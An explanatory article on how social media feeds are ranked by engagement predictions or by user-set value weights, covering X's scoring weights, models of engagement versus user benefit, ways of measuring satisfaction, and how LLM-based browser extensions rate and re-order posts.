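# Social media feeds ranked by weights the user sets: how they work, how the controls are designed, and whether users are more satisfied

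## Engagement ranking and the proposal to let users set the weights

Most large social media platforms order their feeds by engagement ranking, in which software predicts how likely a user is to click, like, reply to, share or keep watching each post, and puts the posts with the highest predictions first. Value-weighted ranking is an alternative in which the user sets how much humour, achievement, informative material or other qualities the feed should show, and software re-orders the posts to match. Researchers have built such systems, often as browser extensions, and tried them on people's own feeds. The results help show whether users can steer a feed, whether they can see the difference, and whether they are more satisfied. These are separate questions, because users may not notice even a large change, or may notice it and dislike it.

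### How a platform assembles a feed

In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes the process that most large platforms share. A quick first step, candidate generation, cuts the platform's posts down to a few hundred that might suit the user. This step can be crude because it does not order the posts. A slower model then scores each candidate. Final adjustments include spreading out posts by the same author, so that a user who often likes one account does not get a screen full of it.

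The documentation that X (2026) published with its code in May describes how the platform, formerly Twitter, ranks its "For You" feed. The system takes candidates from the accounts a user follows and from a similarity search across everyone else's posts. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked accounts and posts with muted words. For each remaining post, a model estimates the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions. Some are deliberate, like replying or following the author, while others take little thought, like lingering on a post or expanding a photo. Four are complaints: marking the post "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. The system combines these estimates into a score, lowers the scores of posts by repeated authors, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, then sorts the posts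 and keeps the top ones. A final check removes spam, gore and deleted posts.

According to Narayanan, most models base these estimates on how similar users engaged with similar posts in the past. The estimates are not very accurate for any one person. On most platforms, users engage with less than 1% of recommended posts, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. But the order still matters a lot, because people stop scrolling. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, so moving a post to the bottom comes close to hiding it.

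### The weights already in the formula

Fifteen probabilities do not put anything in order until someone turns them into a single number. X multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, passes on the weights that a Business Insider reporter found in X's source code that August. A like counted 0.5, a repost about 1, a follow about 4, and a reply, a quote or a share by direct message about 5. A share in which the user copies the post's link counted about 20. Suppose the candidates for some user include a joke and a political argument, with the following (invented) probabilities:

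| Action | Weight | Joke: chance | Joke: points | Argument: chance | Argument: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.10 | 4% | 0.02 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 6% | 0.30 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.10 |
| Score | | | 0.17 | | 0.42 |

The argument ranks first, although the user is five times as likely to like the joke. Raising the weight of a like from 0.5 to 3, with the predictions and other weights unchanged, puts the joke first, with a score of 0.67 to the argument's 0.52.

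Complaints carry negative weights, and these can be much larger. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* puts the August weight of "not interested" at −43.2, though this figure comes from one user, Mick, reading X's code and not from a company statement. At that weight, a 1% chance that the user would mark the argument "not interested" cancels its whole score.

Someone has to decide how many likes a reply is worth, because behavioural data cannot settle it. Companies do test changes to their formulas, usually against measures such as how many people open the app each day, but someone has to choose those measures too. (On some platforms a trained model combines the predictions, and the choice is what the model learns to maximise.) The weights also change. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that in 2023 a like was worth half a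 retweet, a reply 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered 75. By August 2026 a like was still worth about half a repost, but a reply was worth only about five. By December, on Mick's reading, the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 and that of "not interested" had fallen to −55.72. Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023) that Twitter stored its weights separately from the code because it needed to adjust them often.

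A platform that ranks by a formula like this one therefore has to use weights, and it normally sets them itself. X now lets outsiders read its ranking code and has added a settings page where users can see how the system treated their own posts, Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub* in August 2026. Users who can read the weights still can't necessarily change them.

### Weighing qualities instead of reactions

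Value-weighted ranking uses the same arithmetic as engagement ranking but with different inputs. A value here is any quality that a post can express and that a user may want more or less of. Values include "Caring" and "Achievement", which psychologists use to describe what motivates people, as well as qualities like "Adding humor". A weight is a number, usually from −1 to 1, that represents how much more or less of a value the user wants. The inventory is the set of posts available to rank. A classifier is a model, now usually a large language model (LLM), that rates how strongly each post expresses each value.

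*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rates each available post for the values it expresses, combines those ratings with the user's weights into a score, and sorts the posts by score. A positive weight on a value moves posts that express it up the feed, and a negative weight moves them down without removing them.

A feed can rank the joke and the argument by a user's weights without predicting what that user will click. Suppose a classifier rates each post from 0 to 2 on several qualities. The joke gets 2 for humour and nothing else, and the argument gets 2 for being informative and 1 for hostility. A user who sets humour at 1, informative material at 0.5 and hostility at −0.5 gives the joke a score of 2 and the argument 0.5, so the joke appears first. Another user, who sets humour at 0.2, informative material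 at 1 and hostility at 0, gives the joke 0.4 and the argument 2, and sees the argument first.

People easily confuse a feed ranked by user-set weights with a chronological feed, which also does not use predictions. A chronological feed orders posts by time, regardless of their content. Graber (2023) pointed out in *Algorithmic choice*, a post on the blog of the social network Bluesky, that this is also an algorithm, though a very simple one. It is not neutral either, since accounts with a large reach still tend to gain more, as Narayanan observes.

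A topic filter is more similar, but it goes by what a post is about, whereas a value concerns what the post expresses. A joke and a tirade about the same football match share a topic but little else. The distinction is less clear in practice. Since June 2026, Threads, Meta's text-based network, has let users privately ask for more or less of a topic for one, three or seven days. Syzov (2026), in *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж*, illustrates the feature with a request for more baseball and less stressful news, where "stressful" looks more like a value than a topic.

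Content moderation differs from user-set weights mainly in who decides and for how many people. A platform applies one set of rules to everybody and concentrates on posts bad enough to remove or suppress. It may also demote a post without removing it. This is also down-ranking, but the consequences are much bigger than when a user down-ranks a post with a personal weight, which changes only that user's feed. In a simulation by Narayanan, cutting the chance that users would see a post by 10% hardly changed its reach, while cutting it by 20% reduced its reach tenfold, because people who never see a post cannot pass it on.

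### Where the proposal came from

Platforms rank by engagement partly because every post they show produces an immediate record of what the user did. A company may also want contented users, steady revenue and perhaps a healthier society, but its system can't use those goals directly to choose the next post. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that companies tune feeds for long sessions and frequent return visits because those measure the attention they can sell to advertisers.

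Critics say engagement ranking serves too narrow a set of aims. *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms*, a 2023 paper by Bernstein, Christin and colleagues at Stanford, argues that feeds already embed values, chiefly the individual user's agency, enjoyment and stimulation, but have no way to account for effects on groups or on democracy. Feeds may serve even the individual badly. The paper cites research in which Americans preferred positive emotions and mostly posted positive things, yet were more influenced by other people's angry, disgusted or fearful posts.

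They also concede that platforms have not relied on engagement alone for years. Facebook, for example, surveyed users about particular posts so it could demote clickbait that people clicked on but disliked. But these corrections are piecemeal, and companies tend to weaken them when they reduce usage. Facebook once trained a model to identify posts that users considered "bad for the world". The first version worked, but people opened the app less often, so the company deployed a weaker one, according to Narayanan.

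Bernstein and colleagues proposed writing societal values into the ranking formula directly. For a long time the obstacle was measurement. Lists of words can catch a few simple qualities, but ordinary language defeats them quickly. Social scientists, on the other hand, had spent decades refining questionnaires and rating guides for things like hostility between parties, and by 2023 LLMs could follow such a guide. The recipe has four steps:

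1. Choose an established measure of the value.
2. Rewrite it as instructions for a model.
3. Check the model's ratings against those of trained people.
4. Add the rating to the ranking formula.

Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) gave the first worked example in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 rate posts on each of the eight components of a measure of anti-democratic attitudes. On support for partisan violence, for example, a post gets 1 if it has no such support, no partisan name-calling and no emotion or exaggeration; 2 if it has name-calling or emotion but no support for violence; and 3 if it has all of these. GPT-4's ratings closely matched those of expert annotators. In preregistered experiments with American partisans, feeds that took the ratings into account reduced animosity towards the other party, compared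 with engagement ranking.

That is good evidence that the recipe can work for one value. But the rating scale doesn't fully measure that value, because a post that endorses violence calmly, without name-calling, fits none of the three grades. Bernstein and colleagues expect such gaps and warn that a ranking system may exploit them. They also warn that promoting one value can damage another, as had already happened at Facebook. In 2018 the company changed its formula to favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family, and at one point weighted a reshare 30 times as heavily as a like. Misinformation spread further as a result. In 2020 the company cut the reshare weight to 1.5.

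### Who holds the controls

If values conflict, somebody has to choose between them, and the 2023 proposal left open who that should be. One option it raised was for platforms to offer users "levers, dials, or controls". This avoids the objection that a single chief executive should not decide what a whole society reads. It also changes the project, which originally aimed to protect things that individuals do not necessarily look after when they scroll. A person who enjoys partisan fury can use a dial to get more of it. Bernstein and colleagues accept that someone would have to study the combined effect of these personal choices.

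Jahanbakhsh and colleagues describe three options for who sets the weights. A platform could set them for everyone, a community could set them for its members, or each user could set their own. The second option could work on Mastodon, a network of separately run servers, if it adopted ranked feeds. They do not claim to settle which option is best, but they give reasons for taking user control seriously. Some people never want to see misinformation, while others want to know what their relatives are reading so that they can talk to them about it, and no central setting suits both. People without proper controls already try to influence their feeds by guesswork, for example by liking posts they do not care about in the hope of crowding out ones they dislike.

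Bluesky built its network around this idea. Graber wrote of replacing a single company's "master algorithm" with a "marketplace of algorithms" that outside developers could supply and users could switch between. The biggest platforms work differently, and researchers who want to test new controls on them cannot change the ranking code directly.

A browser extension, a small program that the user installs in a web browser, gets around this by rearranging a page after the platform has sent it. The platform does not have to give permission or even know. Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, used one to offer people on X a library of 78 values, and argued that tools like this can put the missing values into feeds today. But an extension can only rearrange posts that the platform has already selected, largely by predicted engagement, so a user who asks for more humour gets the funniest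 of those posts rather than the funniest on X.

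## Clicks, stated wishes and the ways of measuring satisfaction

Asking users to set weights is useful only if their answers give a ranking system information that their clicks do not. Economists have tended to trust what people do over what they say. Stafford's *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice* gives the example of people who say they want a town centre with independent bookshops but order their books online until the bookshops close. The wish for bookshops is a stated preference (what people say they want when asked), and the online orders show a revealed preference (what their behaviour suggests they want). Engagement ranking relies on revealed preferences, and value-weighted ranking with user-set weights relies on stated ones.

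Some researchers add a third kind, reflective preferences. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) defines these as the preferences that emerge when people consider their goals, their values and how they want a feed to shape their time. They can differ from both clicks and stated wishes. A user might click on every election story, say they want "more news" when asked, and decide after some thought that they want one good summary a day.

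### How more use can mean less benefit

A company that wanted only to please its users could still harm them by following their clicks. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this can happen, using a model in which each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. The deliberate self thinks ahead, and the paper treats its preferences as the user's real ones. It compares the user to a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps. The host can't tell from the bowl whether the guest loves crisps or is hoping the host will move them.

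In the model, a visit to the feed works like this:

1. Each post is worth v to the deliberate self for as long as it is still interested. Each post also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
2. After each post there is a chance q that the deliberate self wants to continue. Otherwise it has had enough, and later posts are worth nothing to it.
3. There is a chance p that a post hooks the impulsive self, in which case the user moves to the next post without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.
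4. If the post does not hook the impulsive self, the deliberate self decides whether to stay.

A visit therefore has a wanted part, sometimes followed by an unwanted part. The wanted part lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average, and each of those posts brings a net benefit of v − W. The unwanted part lasts p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each of those costs the user W. Adding the two parts together gives:

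posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The deliberate self can foresee all this, and the user does not open the app if the expected net benefit is negative.

Suppose that a post is worth 3, that the user's time is worth 1 per post, and that q is 0.5. The wanted part then lasts two posts and brings a benefit of 4. Now suppose that the company makes its posts more moreish and changes nothing else:

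| Moreishness (p) | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

As moreishness increases, the user views more posts but benefits less from the visit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if nothing else changes, engagement always peaks at the point where the visit is worth nothing to the user. Past that point, the user quits. A company that tracked only the length of visits would see them grow steadily until the user left without warning.

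The company could instead make its posts interesting for longer, raising q to 0.8 and leaving p at 0. The user would again view five posts, but the net benefit would be 10, compared with 1 for the feed with a moreishness of 0.75. Both visits are the same length, so the company cannot use length to tell which feed it has built. Changing who ranks the posts would not help, since, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, a browser extension that re-ranked them using only the user's activity would have the same problem.

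Engagement can be a good guide to what benefits users. Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising it comes close to maximising the user's benefit if no content is very moreish and all content is about equally valuable. Moreish posts may also be better, in which case some extra moreishness can leave the user better off. But engagement can mislead even when users don't lose self-control, for example when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short video that would have been enough.

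The model cannot measure how moreish real feeds are. It also leaves out habits and assumes that users can judge fairly accurately what a visit will be worth to them. Its most important assumption here is that the deliberate self is right, and anyone who wants users to set the weights has to defend a similar claim.

### From clicks to sliders

Even if clicks mislead, it does not follow that sliders will do better. The argument for user-set weights needs four claims to be true:

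1. Behaviour misstates what people want.
2. People know what they want.
3. They can express it through the controls.
4. The ranking software can carry it out.

There is some direct evidence that people's behaviour differs from their stated wishes. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, gave young American adults one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. The participants then saw eight new posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them, according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but did not engage more with the high-quality sources.

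The researchers selected these 20 people because they showed a gap, so the results don't show how common the gap is. The test for a gap was also fairly loose. Participants passed if they engaged with low-quality news and gave that type of content one coin or less, when an even split would have given each post only 1.25 coins.

A more basic objection is that a gap between clicks and coins does not show which is the better measure of what people want. Participants lose nothing by giving a coin to a fact-checker, and it makes them look good, so their clicks may be the more accurate measure. Researchers call this problem social desirability bias. Because of it, Kim and colleagues asked participants in follow-up interviews to build a feed for a fictional person instead of for themselves. The participants mostly found these feeds more satisfying than one ranked by engagement. But that is weak evidence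 about their own feeds, since they had built one of the two feeds themselves, for somebody else, and the engagement feed was not personalised to anyone.

Whether people know what they want is a separate question, and there are several reasons to doubt that they do. One is that a wish may be aspirational, as when a user asks for long science articles because they would like to be someone who reads them, but scrolls past them every evening. Ashton and Franklin (2022) use the term "guilty pleasure" for something that a person likes while wishing that they didn't. If celebrity gossip is a user's guilty pleasure, a weight of −1 on it would respect their wish but take away the pleasure, and it is not obvious that they would be better off. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, go further and challenge the usual justification for recommender systems, that satisfying people's preferences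 makes them better off. If they are right, sliders need a better justification too.

People may also have no settled wish to report. One participant in Kim and colleagues' study thought that many users "don't have a strong preference", and another thought that users might feel liberal on some days and "something else" on others. Barua and colleagues argue that preferences often take shape only while people are using a feed, and that people forget settings they have made on a separate page. A personality questionnaire cannot simply supply the right weights either, because the values people hold may differ from the ones they want to see in their feeds, as Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note. For example, an ambitious person may not enjoy reading about other people's promotions.

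The proposal is still viable despite these doubts. Stated wishes can be useful without being perfect, because clicks are imperfect too and users can change settings they regret. But the doubts are a reason not to treat a slider position as the user's true preference.

People who know what they want may still find it hard to say. Popowski, Wu and colleagues call this the articulation gap in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026). Someone who asks for "funny posts" has not said how much sarcasm they will tolerate, and may not think about it until they see a sarcastic post. With sliders, users don't have to describe what they want in words, but they do have to guess how a change will affect the feed, which is harder when several values conflict. Independent sliders also can't express conditions, such as wanting caring posts only when the subject is politics.

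The articulation gap seems partly fixable. Popowski and colleagues asked 400 people to describe the feed they wanted on Bluesky. An LLM then interviewed some of them, asking what the feed was for and raising cases they might have missed. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview to the one based on their first description, 29% preferred the earlier feed and 23% were neutral. The others received similar instructions but rewrote their descriptions alone, and their preferences split almost evenly. The questions themselves appear to have helped, since a second attempt alone was not enough.

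The software can also fail a user who has set the sliders well. A classifier may rate a post differently than the user would. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that their LLM's ratings were on average slightly closer to the consensus of human raters than a single human rater's were. That is a good result, but the raters also disagreed with each other, and a user who disagrees with the consensus will find some posts in the wrong place. Changing the weights also cannot bring in a post that is missing from the inventory.

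If users turn out to be no happier with a feed they have set themselves, they may have already liked the old feed, asked for the wrong thing, expressed their wishes poorly, or asked for something the software could not deliver. Researchers can't tell which of these explanations is right from a single measure of satisfaction.

### What each measure can show

The narrowest measure is a rating of a single post. Platforms ask users, for example, whether a post was worth their time. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) asked people about posts from their own Twitter timelines. These ratings can identify posts that people click on but wish they had not seen. Surveys can also sample users at random, whereas a small minority often produces most of the clicks and likes.

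But the answers depend heavily on the question. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 18 specialists, including people from seven large platforms. Several of them had found that users answer differently when asked whether they like a post and whether it is "good for the world". Users rarely choose anything but 4 or 5 on five-point scales, which may be why YouTube has used a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Ratings of single posts also don't measure the combined effect of the posts in a feed, since a user might enjoy each of ten jokes about the same politician and still get tired of the feed.

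Asking people to choose between two whole feeds avoids that problem and the crowding at the top of the scale. But the result depends on which two feeds are compared. In the experiment by Popowski and colleagues, both feeds came from the user's own descriptions, so the 48% figure shows that the interview helped, but not whether either feed is better than engagement ranking. A choice also doesn't show how strongly the user prefers the chosen feed, or whether they would still prefer it a month later. And people who know which feed they designed may favour it because of the work they put in.

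A rating given after a period of use comes closer to what most people mean by satisfaction, but it hardly changes when the ranking does. Even Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions" raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5%. According to Cunningham and colleagues, most ranking changes have effects too small to detect reliably, even in platforms' own experiments. Letting users set the weights might have a larger effect than a typical ranking change, but a small trial that finds no difference in satisfaction is weak evidence that none exists.

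Well-being is even harder to shift, because much of it has nothing to do with social media. Cunningham and colleagues put the typical effect of a ranking change on well-being, polarisation and similar outcomes at less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. By the standard formula, an experiment needs about 6,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. Effects are easier to detect with narrower questions. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, for instance, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, while general well-being did not change. Cunningham and colleagues caution that such null results do not show that platforms have no effect on well-being.

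Regret is a more direct test of whether behaviour matches what people want. A researcher can ask users how long they meant to spend on a feed and compare the answer with how long they stayed. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the difference is the unwanted part of the visit, so it measures moreishness. In the worked example, the difference is zero posts when p is 0 and three posts when p is 0.75. But a small difference does not show that a feed is good, since people who never open an app also have nothing to regret. And if users feel that they ought to regret scrolling, their answers will have the same bias as the coins.

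Platforms record time spent automatically, but it is not enough to tell whether users are satisfied. Five posts brought a benefit of 1 in one version of the example and 10 in the other. A fall in time spent is also ambiguous, because a user who leaves after ten minutes may have found what they came for or may have given up. The effect of a ranking change can also reverse over time. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality checks, such as the demotion of clickbait. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time fell by 0.5% within three weeks but had more than recovered after three months.

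Whether people keep coming back is more informative, because opening an app is a more deliberate choice than scrolling to the next post. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest looking at return visits together with visit length, since longer visits by fewer people would be a sign of moreish content. But people also return to apps out of habit or because their friends are there. When a tool is optional, disuse can also be mistaken for dissatisfaction, since someone who stops adjusting their weights may be content with them or may have forgotten they exist.

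Recognizability, unlike these other measures, is about whether people can notice a ranking's effect on their feed. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues showed people two unlabelled versions of their own feed, one ranked by engagement and one by values. When the ranking used a single value, they asked which feed contained more content reflecting that value. Participants chose correctly in about three-quarters of trials, compared with the half expected from guessing. They could earn a bonus for getting every answer right, which gave them a reason to look for the value rather than pick the feed they preferred.

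A high score is good evidence that the controls and the software work, because users can recognise their settings in a feed only if the classifier, the scoring and the limited inventory let those settings take effect. It is not evidence that users are satisfied. A user who asks for more "Caring" may instantly recognise a feed full of charity appeals and find it tedious. Another may enjoy a slightly less hostile feed but be unable to tell it from the alternative. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues leave open whether people would choose value-ranked feeds over engagement-ranked ones in the long run. To find out, researchers would have to ask people which of the two unlabelled feeds they would rather keep, and ask again after they had used both for some weeks.

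## How a browser extension scores and re-orders a feed

Once a user of Alexandria, the extension for X by Kolluri and colleagues, has set weights for some values, the software does the rest:

1. The extension silently scrolls through the user's "For You" feed until it has collected about 70 posts.
2. It sends these posts to the researchers' server.
3. The server asks GPT-4o-mini, a small LLM from OpenAI, to rate each post on every active value, meaning every value with a weight other than zero. A rating of 0 means that the post does not reflect the value, 1 that it reflects it weakly and 2 that it reflects it strongly. The model takes into account the text, any images and the details of any link.
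4. For each post, the software multiplies each rating by the user's weight for that value and adds up the results.
5. It sorts the posts by this score and shows the highest first.

The whole process takes five to ten seconds on average, much of it waiting for X to supply the posts. It starts again whenever the user changes a setting or scrolls far enough to need more posts.

The silent scrolling is needed because X delivers only about 35 posts at a time. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a practical guide for researchers, explains why this makes it harder to move posts up than down. An extension can move a post down by holding it back and reinserting it once the user has scrolled, say, 100 posts further. But to move a post up, it must first fetch posts that the user would not otherwise have reached for some time.

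In the simplest method the guide describes, an extension waits until the posts are on the screen and then rearranges them. For changes to a whole feed, Piccardi and colleagues recommend re-ordering the posts before they appear. When the browser requests posts from X, the extension holds the reply, changes the order of the posts in it and then lets it through. X's own code shows the usual loading symbol while the user waits, then draws the page as normal.

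### Two variations on the same design

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' system works in a similar way but rates posts in more detail. It uses GPT-4o, a larger model, to rate every post from 0 to 6 on each of 19 values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The prompt includes a definition of each value and two posts the researchers rated by hand. The system rates posts on all 19 values in advance, so it only has to redo the sums when the user moves a slider, and the feed can change almost at once.

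The extension in this case only collected the posts. Participants saw the top 20 posts, from a pool of roughly 210 to 270, on a separate website that looked like X. The ranking therefore affected what people saw much more than it does in Alexandria, where a post ranked 60th out of 70 is still there for anyone who keeps scrolling. On the researchers' website, a post with that rank did not appear at all.

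Extensions of this kind can also apply weights that the user did not choose. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used one to test several researcher-designed rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X. One of them scored posts like this:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

"Bridging" here is an average of ratings for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The extension worked on about the first 30 to 50 posts. It left advertisements and posts without text in place and moved the other posts around them. On average, a post moved by about 30% of the batch's length, or 15 places in a batch of 50.

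### The scoring formula

Both systems with user-set weights use the same formula. If r is a post's rating on a value and w is the user's weight for that value, the post's score s is

s = r₁w₁ + r₂w₂ + r₃w₃ + …

with one term for each value. Take an invented user who wants more humour (a weight of 0.8), somewhat more informative material (0.5) and less about other people's achievements (−0.6). Four invented posts, rated on Alexandria's scale, would score as follows. The last column shows what happens if the user cuts the weight on informative material to 0.3.

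| Post | Humour | Informative | Achievement | Score | Score after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer with a joke in it | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Joke | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Photo of a sunset | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Promotion announcement | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

At first the explainer ranks highest, because its information makes up for its weaker humour. After the cut, the joke ranks above it. The sunset expresses none of the three values, so it stays between the posts the user wants more of and the one they want less of. A funny promotion announcement, rated 2 for humour and 2 for achievement, would score 0.4 and rank just above the sunset.

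The joke and the explainer change places when the weight on informative material passes 0.4. At exactly 0.4 they both score 1.6, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues keep tied posts in the order that X gave them. If a user of Alexandria sets only one weight, the 70 posts can have only three different scores, so the formula sorts them into three groups and another rule has to set the order within each group. The scale from 0 to 6 allows seven groups.

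The formula also means that only the relative sizes of the weights affect the order. If the user in the example halved all three weights, every score would halve and the feed would stay the same. Likewise, a user who has set only one value will get the same feed with a weight of 0.1 as with a weight of 1, so moving that slider from "a little more" to "much more" is expected to change nothing.

Because the formula adds up the values, it favours posts that express many of them. Suppose a user gives five values a weight of 1. A post that weakly expresses all five scores 5, while a post that strongly expresses two of them scores 4. The first post ranks higher, though the user may well prefer the second.

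Jahanbakhsh and colleagues considered a stricter alternative, in which the user ranks their values and the software always satisfies a higher value before a lower one. In the example, a user who put humour first would always see the joke above the explainer, however informative the explainer was. They chose a weighted sum because, in Schwartz's theory, people trade values off against each other. A weighted sum is also common in industry and fairly easy to understand. They could have added predicted engagement as another weighted term, but left it out because X had already ranked every post by engagement.

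### How accurate the ratings are

The extension calculates scores exactly, but the ratings it uses are a model's judgements and can be wrong. A one-point error changes a post's score by the full weight of the value. If the model overlooked the explainer's humour and rated it 0 instead of 1, the explainer's score would fall from 1.8 to 1.0 and the joke would move ahead of it. If the model rated the promotion announcement 1 for achievement instead of 2, the announcement's score would rise only to −0.6 and it would still come last. In this example, one-point errors can reorder posts with similar scores but cannot bring an unwanted post to the top.

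To find out how common such errors are, Kolluri and colleagues tested 12 of Alexandria's 78 values. For each value, five people rated about 30 posts, and the researchers took the rounded average as the correct answer. The model was right 81.2% of the time about whether the value was present. Its mean error was 0.45 on the scale from 0 to 2, equivalent to being off by one point on 45% of the ratings. A single human rater differed from the average of the other four by 0.61.

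The model was closer to the consensus than a typical person was, but the comparison probably overstates its advantage a little, because the researchers compared the model with a rounded average and the human raters with an unrounded one. For example, a model that rates a post 1 when the human average is 1.2 has an error of zero, because the average is rounded to 1, while a person who rates it 1 when the others average 1.25 has an error of 0.25.

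The results varied a lot between values. On "Biological and Physiological needs" the model always agreed with the raters about whether the value was present. On "Restraint" it agreed only 68.8% of the time, and its mean error was larger than a human rater's. On "Knowledge, informativeness", the value closest to "informative" in the example, it agreed on 73.3% of posts. Humour was not among the 12 values tested.

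The posts in the test were also easier than those in a real feed, because the researchers first used a model to remove posts that an outsider would struggle to understand. This would exclude many in-jokes and fragments of conversations. The researchers also told the model to treat looking like spam as one sign that a post was incomprehensible. "Spam, Reposts, Bots" was one of the values tested, so the filter may have removed many of the posts that would have tested that value best.

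They also chose roughly equal numbers of posts that the model had rated 0, 1 and 2. This was sensible, since a random sample might have contained hardly any examples of a rare value. But it means that the 81.2% does not apply to an ordinary feed, where false alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose 5 posts out of 70 express some value, and the model finds all of them but also wrongly finds the value in 10% of the other 65. The user would then get six or seven wrong posts mixed in with the five right ones, even though the model rated more than 90% of the 70 posts correctly.

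Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used a larger set of human ratings, from *Whose Values?* (2025), for which 1,079 people rated 5,211 posts on Schwartz's values. They used the roughly 4,500 posts rated by at least four people. On the scale from 0 to 6, GPT-4o's mean error was 0.95, compared with 1.07 for a single human rater. GPT-4o also did better on a measure that penalises large errors more heavily.

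Human raters had lower error than the model on three of the 19 values. The largest gap was on "Personal security", where the model's error was 0.63 and the raters' was 0.46. The gap on "Achievement" was small (0.98 for the model and 0.93 for the raters), but someone tired of other people's promotions might want to turn that value down.

Errors on different values are hard to compare because a value that rarely appears is easy to rate correctly. A model that rated every post 0 would have a low error on such a value but be useless for ranking. The human raters' own errors ranged from 0.46 on "Personal security" to 1.62 on "Caring". The error on "Caring" may be higher because that value appears more often and gives people more to disagree about, rather than because the idea is especially vague.

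Newer models may make fewer errors than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which both date from 2024, but they cannot help a user who disagrees with the consensus. *Whose Values?* therefore developed methods for predicting how a particular person would see the values in a post. A system that used these methods would first need some ratings from each user, so it would take longer to set up than a row of sliders.

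### What the model takes a value to mean

Agreement between the model and human raters is only useful if both are rating what the user has in mind. The definitions that Kolluri and colleagues gave the model suggest that sometimes they are not. "Adding humor", for example, is defined as "Incorporating humor in non-humorous contexts", which, taken literally, fits an explainer with a joke in it better than a post that is just a joke. The definition comes from a study of how people respond to tourism organisations on the Chinese network Weibo, where a joke under a hotel advertisement would be humour in a non-humorous context.

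The definition of "Spam, Reposts, Bots" is "Commenting on the presence of unwanted or automated content". Someone who gives this a negative weight presumably wants less spam, but a model that followed the definition would move down posts that complain about spam. The model may instead go by the value's name and do what the user expects. The accuracy test cannot show which of these the model does, because the human raters saw the same definitions. Alexandria also shows users the definitions, but they have to read them to notice that this one doesn't match its name.

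The scale used by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues creates a different gap, because a post gets 0 for a value whether it is unrelated to the value or contradicts it. An attack on religious customs and a photo of a sunset would both get 0 for "Tradition". A user who wants fewer attacks on tradition therefore cannot get this directly from the "Tradition" slider. A positive weight would raise posts that support tradition, but it would not lower the attack relative to the photo.

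To check the whole process, Kolluri and colleagues gave three LLMs pairs of feeds, one in X's order and one re-ordered by a participant's weights. Given the weights, the models picked the feed that followed them 71.3% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model scored 77% and the worst 61%. This is decent evidence that the weights visibly affect the order of real feeds, but weaker evidence that a person would see the effect, since LLMs may share ideas about what counts as, say, "Wisdom".

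### Posts that the extension never receives

Even with perfect ratings, a weight of 1 on "Achievement" cannot raise any posts if none in the batch express that value. This is a practical problem. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that 94.4% of the 212,663 posts in their second experiment expressed at least one of the 19 values, but for each value, most posts scored 0.

A larger batch helps. If one post in 50 strongly expresses a value, a batch of 70 will usually contain one or two such posts, and a batch of 270 will contain about five. But fetching more posts takes longer, and the extra ones still come from X's engagement ranking.

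Sorting in batches also limits how far a post can fall. Stray and colleagues point out that an extension cannot move posts from the second batch into the first, because the user has already seen the first. If an extension sorts each batch of 70 separately, the lowest-scoring post in the first batch will appear just before the highest-scoring post in the second. A user who keeps scrolling will see the feed improve suddenly and then get worse.

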